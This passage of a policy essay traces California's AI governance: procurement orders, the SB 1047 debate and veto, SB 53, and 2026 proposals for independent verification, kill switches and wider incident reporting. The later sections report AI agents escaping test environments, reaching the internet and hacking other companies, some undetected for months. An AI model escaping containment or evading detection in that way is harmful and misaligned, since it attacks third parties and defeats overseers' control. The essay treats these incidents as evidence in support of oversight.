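The 2024 rules cover what a company is selling. On 30 March 2026, Newsom signed an executive order that would add a review of the company's own conduct. It directs the state to plan a process for vetting AI companies partly on how they "attest and explain" their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias, and violations of civil rights and free speech. GovTech's *Newsom Issues New Executive Order on Generative AI* reported that the agencies had 120 days to recommend the changes.

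This brings procurement closer to the kind of influence West described, since a company can't easily have one set of policies for California and another for everyone else. The weak point is the attestation, because a company can describe its safeguards well even if they don't work. The state would need some way to test them.

GovOps also had to recommend ways to keep the state from contracting with companies that courts have found unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. This standard is firmer, but it may seldom apply because companies can settle before a court makes a finding. Another clause lets CDT's chief information security officer review federal decisions to label a company a supply-chain risk. If the officer thinks a label is improper, the state will issue guidance so departments can keep buying from that company.

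The 120-day deadline was 28 July 2026. One task was to give state employees access to vetted AI tools, and by then the state had announced a deal for Claude and released Poppy. Another was to create an application or website that uses generative AI to help the public find services. Newsom introduced this tool, AskCA, on 9 September, six weeks after the deadline, and the Governor of California's *Government, made easier* (2026) presents it as a result of the order.

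AskCA is still a prototype. Its early testers included more than 140 fire recovery leaders and wildfire survivors, a dozen job seekers and over 100 general users, according to *Newsom Unveils AskCA, AI Assistant to Help Californians Navigate State Services* (2026). It is unclear whether the agencies finished their recommendations on vetting vendors in time. The recommendations would bind a company only after the state wrote them into its solicitations and contracts.

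Newsom signed a separate order on AI and the workforce on 21 May 2026. In March he had announced a statewide online consultation on how California should respond to AI's effect on jobs.

The clearest concession California has won from AI developers so far is a lower price. *California Partners With Anthropic to Bring Claude AI Tools* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that the June deal gives state agencies half-price access to Claude, along with training and technical support. On 4 December 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California’s public servants* announced similar terms for ChatGPT Enterprise, with half off usage and no monthly per-user platform fee. Companies willing to halve their prices for the state's business might also accept conditions on testing or misuse, but California has the most leverage to ask for these before it signs.

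## The dispute over regulating the most capable models

California's procurement rules bind only companies that want to sell to the state. In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 to impose safety duties on every developer of very large models. The argument over his bill was mainly about two questions that California is still debating. The first is whether legal duties should depend on what a model might be able to do or on how people use it. The second is whether a developer's own account of its safety work is enough or someone outside the company has to check it. Nicole Elliott has made no known statement on SB 1047 or the bills that followed.

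### What SB 1047 required

The bill covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and cost more than $100 million. It also covered a modified version of such a model if the modification cost more than $10 million. It applied to any developer that did business in California, wherever the developer was based.

Before training began, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent one. Critical harms included:

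- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage
- crimes on the same scale that a model committed largely on its own
- other harms of comparable severity

If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. From 2026, an independent auditor would check each company's compliance every year. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers. It did not require developers to get a licence or a state official's approval before selling a model.

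The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May 2024. In August, Wiener softened it in response to industry advice. He dropped a proposed new regulator and the penalty of perjury for false statements, and changed the standard developers had to meet from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The Assembly passed this version 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to it 30–9 the next day. Senate opposition grew even though the bill was now milder, perhaps because companies and members of Congress lobbied harder once it looked likely to pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, and the Assembly vote was six short of that.

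### The arguments for and against the bill

Wiener called SB 1047 a "light-touch, basic safety bill", and his best argument was that it required little that the companies hadn't already promised to do. Leading developers had voluntarily committed to testing their models, most recently at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nobody can enforce these commitments, and a company that keeps them may fall behind a rival that skips the tests. A statute would require both companies to test. Congress had not passed one, and California had previously passed its own laws where federal law was lacking, on consumer privacy and net neutrality.

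Supporters also wanted the duties to apply before release because some mistakes are hard to reverse. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can't recall the copies other people have downloaded. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, backed the bill, as did the physicist Max Tegmark, who compared it to the clinical trials a company must run before selling a drug. The bill was less strict than that comparison suggests, because a federal agency decides whether a drug can be sold, while SB 1047 would have left the decision to release a model to its developer and held the developer accountable afterward.

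Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, argued that governments should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. He wanted targeted measures, such as rules against deepfake pornography. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that it makes little sense to hold the motor's maker responsible for both. The analogy works less well for a model that can give detailed advice on building a bomb than for a component that does one simple thing.

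Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, made the more practical objection that they could not control what strangers did with their models or switch off copies on other people's computers. Wiener narrowed the shutdown duty in response. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, still opposed the bill, as did Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The problem of later modifications remained. It seems to me the hardest one for the bill's supporters, because taking reasonable care with an open model might mean not publishing it.

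Other critics said "reasonable care" was too vague and that the bill would strengthen the largest companies, which could best afford to comply. Supporters answered that developers already owed reasonable care under existing law and that the $100 million threshold excluded small companies. OpenAI's opposition to the bill is some evidence against the claim that it would have helped the leading companies.

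### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that California might have to act without Congress. But he objected to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate and to the evidence behind the bill.

He argued that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. The bill took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. It would impose strict standards on a large model even for trivial tasks, but none on a small specialised model that was just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a "false sense of security".

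Part of this objection is an argument for a broader bill. If small models can be equally dangerous, the state has a reason to cover them too, not to exempt large ones. Supporters also saw the threshold as a way to decide who must test, rather than as a measure of danger. A developer knows its computing budget before training starts, but nobody can know at that point how millions of people will use a general-purpose model.

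Rules based on use would also miss many of the harms Wiener had in mind. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot for help with a pathogen isn't using it in a court or a hospital, and a model still in testing has no public use.

Newsom's objection was stronger if he meant that a fixed threshold goes out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. The bill would have let GovOps change the computing threshold starting in 2027, but not the $100 million minimum, so it would not have covered a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train.

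Newsom said that rules should rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. But developers hold most of the evidence, and a state that waits for it before requiring tests may wait a long time. His argument is somewhat persuasive against the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, because in 2024 there was no agreed way to measure such a risk. It is much less persuasive against audits and incident reports, which would have produced some of the evidence he wanted.

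### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom asked outside experts to help the state develop its approach. Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who was then head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, the dean of computing at UC Berkeley. In a press release on the day of the veto, Li welcomed further work with the state under the 2023 order (Governor of California, 2024). She had opposed SB 1047, so the bill's supporters had some reason to expect a report that sided with Newsom.

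In its March 2025 draft, the group asked lawmakers to consider requiring companies to disclose risks, having an independent third party evaluate models, protecting whistleblowers and assessing whether a system is needed to alert the government to harmful models, according to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025). SB 1047 included versions of most of these measures. Koji Flynn-Do of the Secure AI Project, a group that favours safety legislation, told CalMatters that there was "something for people on both sides".

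Newsom thanked the group in the 17 June announcement of its final report (Governor of California, 2025). *California takes another crack at regulating AI* noted that the report "does not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation". The report did say that evidence had grown since March that models which reason step by step could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks. If the evidence can change that much in three months, lawmakers who wait for it to settle may never act. The experts also found computing power the most practical cost-based threshold but preferred to combine it with other measures, which only partly supports Newsom's complaint about size.

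Wiener incorporated much of the report into SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harms | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
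| Release | Not allowed if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Allowed with a published transparency report |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Outside checks | Independent audit every year from 2026 | No required audit |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
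| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as the bill Newsom had vetoed, regardless of how a model is used. Newsom had in practice accepted that developers of large models should have some duties. The revenue test exempts small companies from the heavier duties, but it can also exempt a well-funded laboratory with little revenue.

SB 1047 would have required companies to prevent certain harms, while SB 53 requires them to explain how they intend to prevent those harms and then do what they said. A company that writes an undemanding framework and follows it complies with the law. This probably explains why the industry found SB 53 easier to accept. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had not endorsed the bill, was pleased that California had created a path toward "harmonization with the federal government", and that Meta called the law "a positive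 step".

The law gives the state some ways to check on companies. According to the Governor of California (2025) announcement, companies and the public can report incidents to Cal OES, the attorney general's office can seek penalties, and CDT must recommend updates every year. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks locking in bad policy and acting late leaves people exposed. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies verify those disclosures. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

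"Trust but verify" is a generous description of SB 53. An official who receives a company's summary of its own tests can spot gaps or contradictions, but can't easily tell whether the tests were any good. Singer and colleagues themselves want California to get better at evaluating models and to receive fuller information about serious incidents.

People with relevant expertise also move between the state and the companies. Cuéllar, who helped write both reports, now works at Anthropic. Another *Trust but Verify* writer has joined Cal OES, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. The report's advisory group also includes a Jason Elliott, probably Newsom's former deputy chief of staff.

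### The turn toward outside checks in 2026

According to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026), AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments during 2026, reached the open internet and attacked other companies' systems. One target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. These incidents count against both of Newsom's 2024 arguments. They began in testing, where a rule about public uses would not have applied, and they gave the state the kind of evidence he had said was missing.

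They also exposed a gap in SB 53. The law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, though it separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. An agent that hacks a company and injures nobody might therefore go unreported. SB 1047's broader definition of an incident included a model acting without a user's request in a way that raised the risk of critical harm.

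In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on independent assessment of AI (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems and models for safety and risk. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry for auditors who assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity. These laws help create a supply of qualified assessors. Within days, Newsom took up the separate question of making frontier developers use them.

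Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, gave GovOps until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. It had to consult national experts and Cal OES, and to consider at least four proposals:

- verification organisations placed inside large developers' laboratories, where they would carry out periodic audits and evaluations
- independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must file
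- a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing outside checks that it works
- a wider definition of reportable incidents that includes loss of control

As Kuang pointed out, some of these ideas were in the bill Newsom had vetoed. The order's preamble explains the change by citing the recent incidents, and says that some agents had worked for months without detection to hack other companies. That is a good argument for outside verification, because a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed, but it doesn't prove that an outsider would have noticed sooner. An annual audit of paperwork might well have missed a badly sealed test environment. An embedded team watching the tests would have had a better chance of catching it, but would need access to a company's most valuable secrets and might grow too close to the people it was checking.

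The order placed no new duties on developers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation welcomed it as a way for California to lead a dialogue about people's anxieties over AI (Alajaji, Noble and colleagues, 2026, *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI*). According to Kuang, President Trump had dismissed the calls from within the industry for slower development as a "conspiracy".

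On 23 September, Newsom named four advisers (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). They were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and regulation; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the federal AI Safety Institute. Goldman said the order addressed the hardest questions in the field, including who verifies a laboratory's safety claims and whether anyone can reliably shut a model down.

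GovOps published its recommendations on 18 November, and they went further than the order required. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists mandatory baseline standards for AI companies; independent testing during training, development and deployment; wider incident reporting; and power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The recommendations would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. GovOps Secretary Nick Maduros said that "we don't have to choose between safety and innovation".

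The cap would be the furthest departure from the 2024 veto, because it would restrict how a company builds models inside its own laboratory, before anyone outside has used them. GovOps also recommends that the state set the minimum standards for verifying companies' filings, whereas the order had asked about using standards that a verification organisation judged adequate. The state minimum is safer, because a verifier competing for clients could attract them with easy standards.

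An emergency shutdown would work best on a model that runs only on its developer's servers. It would do little about downloaded copies, so the open-model developers' objection to SB 1047 still stands. A legislature that wants the shutdown power to extend to open models would have to decide whether a developer may publish the weights.

The day after the release, the governor's office published *What they are saying* (2026), a page of exclusively favourable reactions. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing of frontier AI, welcomed a proposal to count a company as a large developer if it spends enough on AI research, whatever its revenue. That would close the gap in SB 53 for laboratories with little revenue. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI had expected the section on the kill switch to be "kind of silly" but found it useful. He also noted that GovOps had left the Legislature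 to decide who pays the verifiers and who selects them.

Those decisions may matter more than the requirement to have a verifier. If AI developers choose and pay their own verifiers, a strict verifier may lose business to a lenient one. The failures of California's producer-paid cannabis laboratories illustrate this problem. The state could assign verifiers or fund them through a levy on the industry, but it would still have to find enough people who understand frontier models and don't depend on the companies that build them.

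Most of this work will fall to Xavier Becerra, the Democrat who won the November 2026 election for governor. On 21 September, LAist's *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that neither he nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would commit to Newsom's proposals, although both thought AI safety was important. After the recommendations came out, Becerra called them "a starting point that I will build on". In his statement, which the Governor of California reproduced, he promised to move quickly with the Legislature on standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and shutdown authority. He said companies "do not get to grade their own safety". He did not mention a cap on recursive self-improvement, and said only that he would "calibrate further" where the evidence called for it.

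On 1 December, Newsom said he would sign another order the following week so that agencies could start preparing for AI safety laws before the Legislature passed them. Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. Newsom didn't name the lawmakers, but McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development. Newsom wanted a special session so that the laws could take effect immediately. With a new Legislature due to take office on 7 December, Wolffe thought Becerra was more likely to make any decision about a special session.

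The September order gives GovOps until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and application procedures for verification organisations. If the Legislature makes outside verification compulsory before then, developers will have to hire verifiers that the state has not yet approved.
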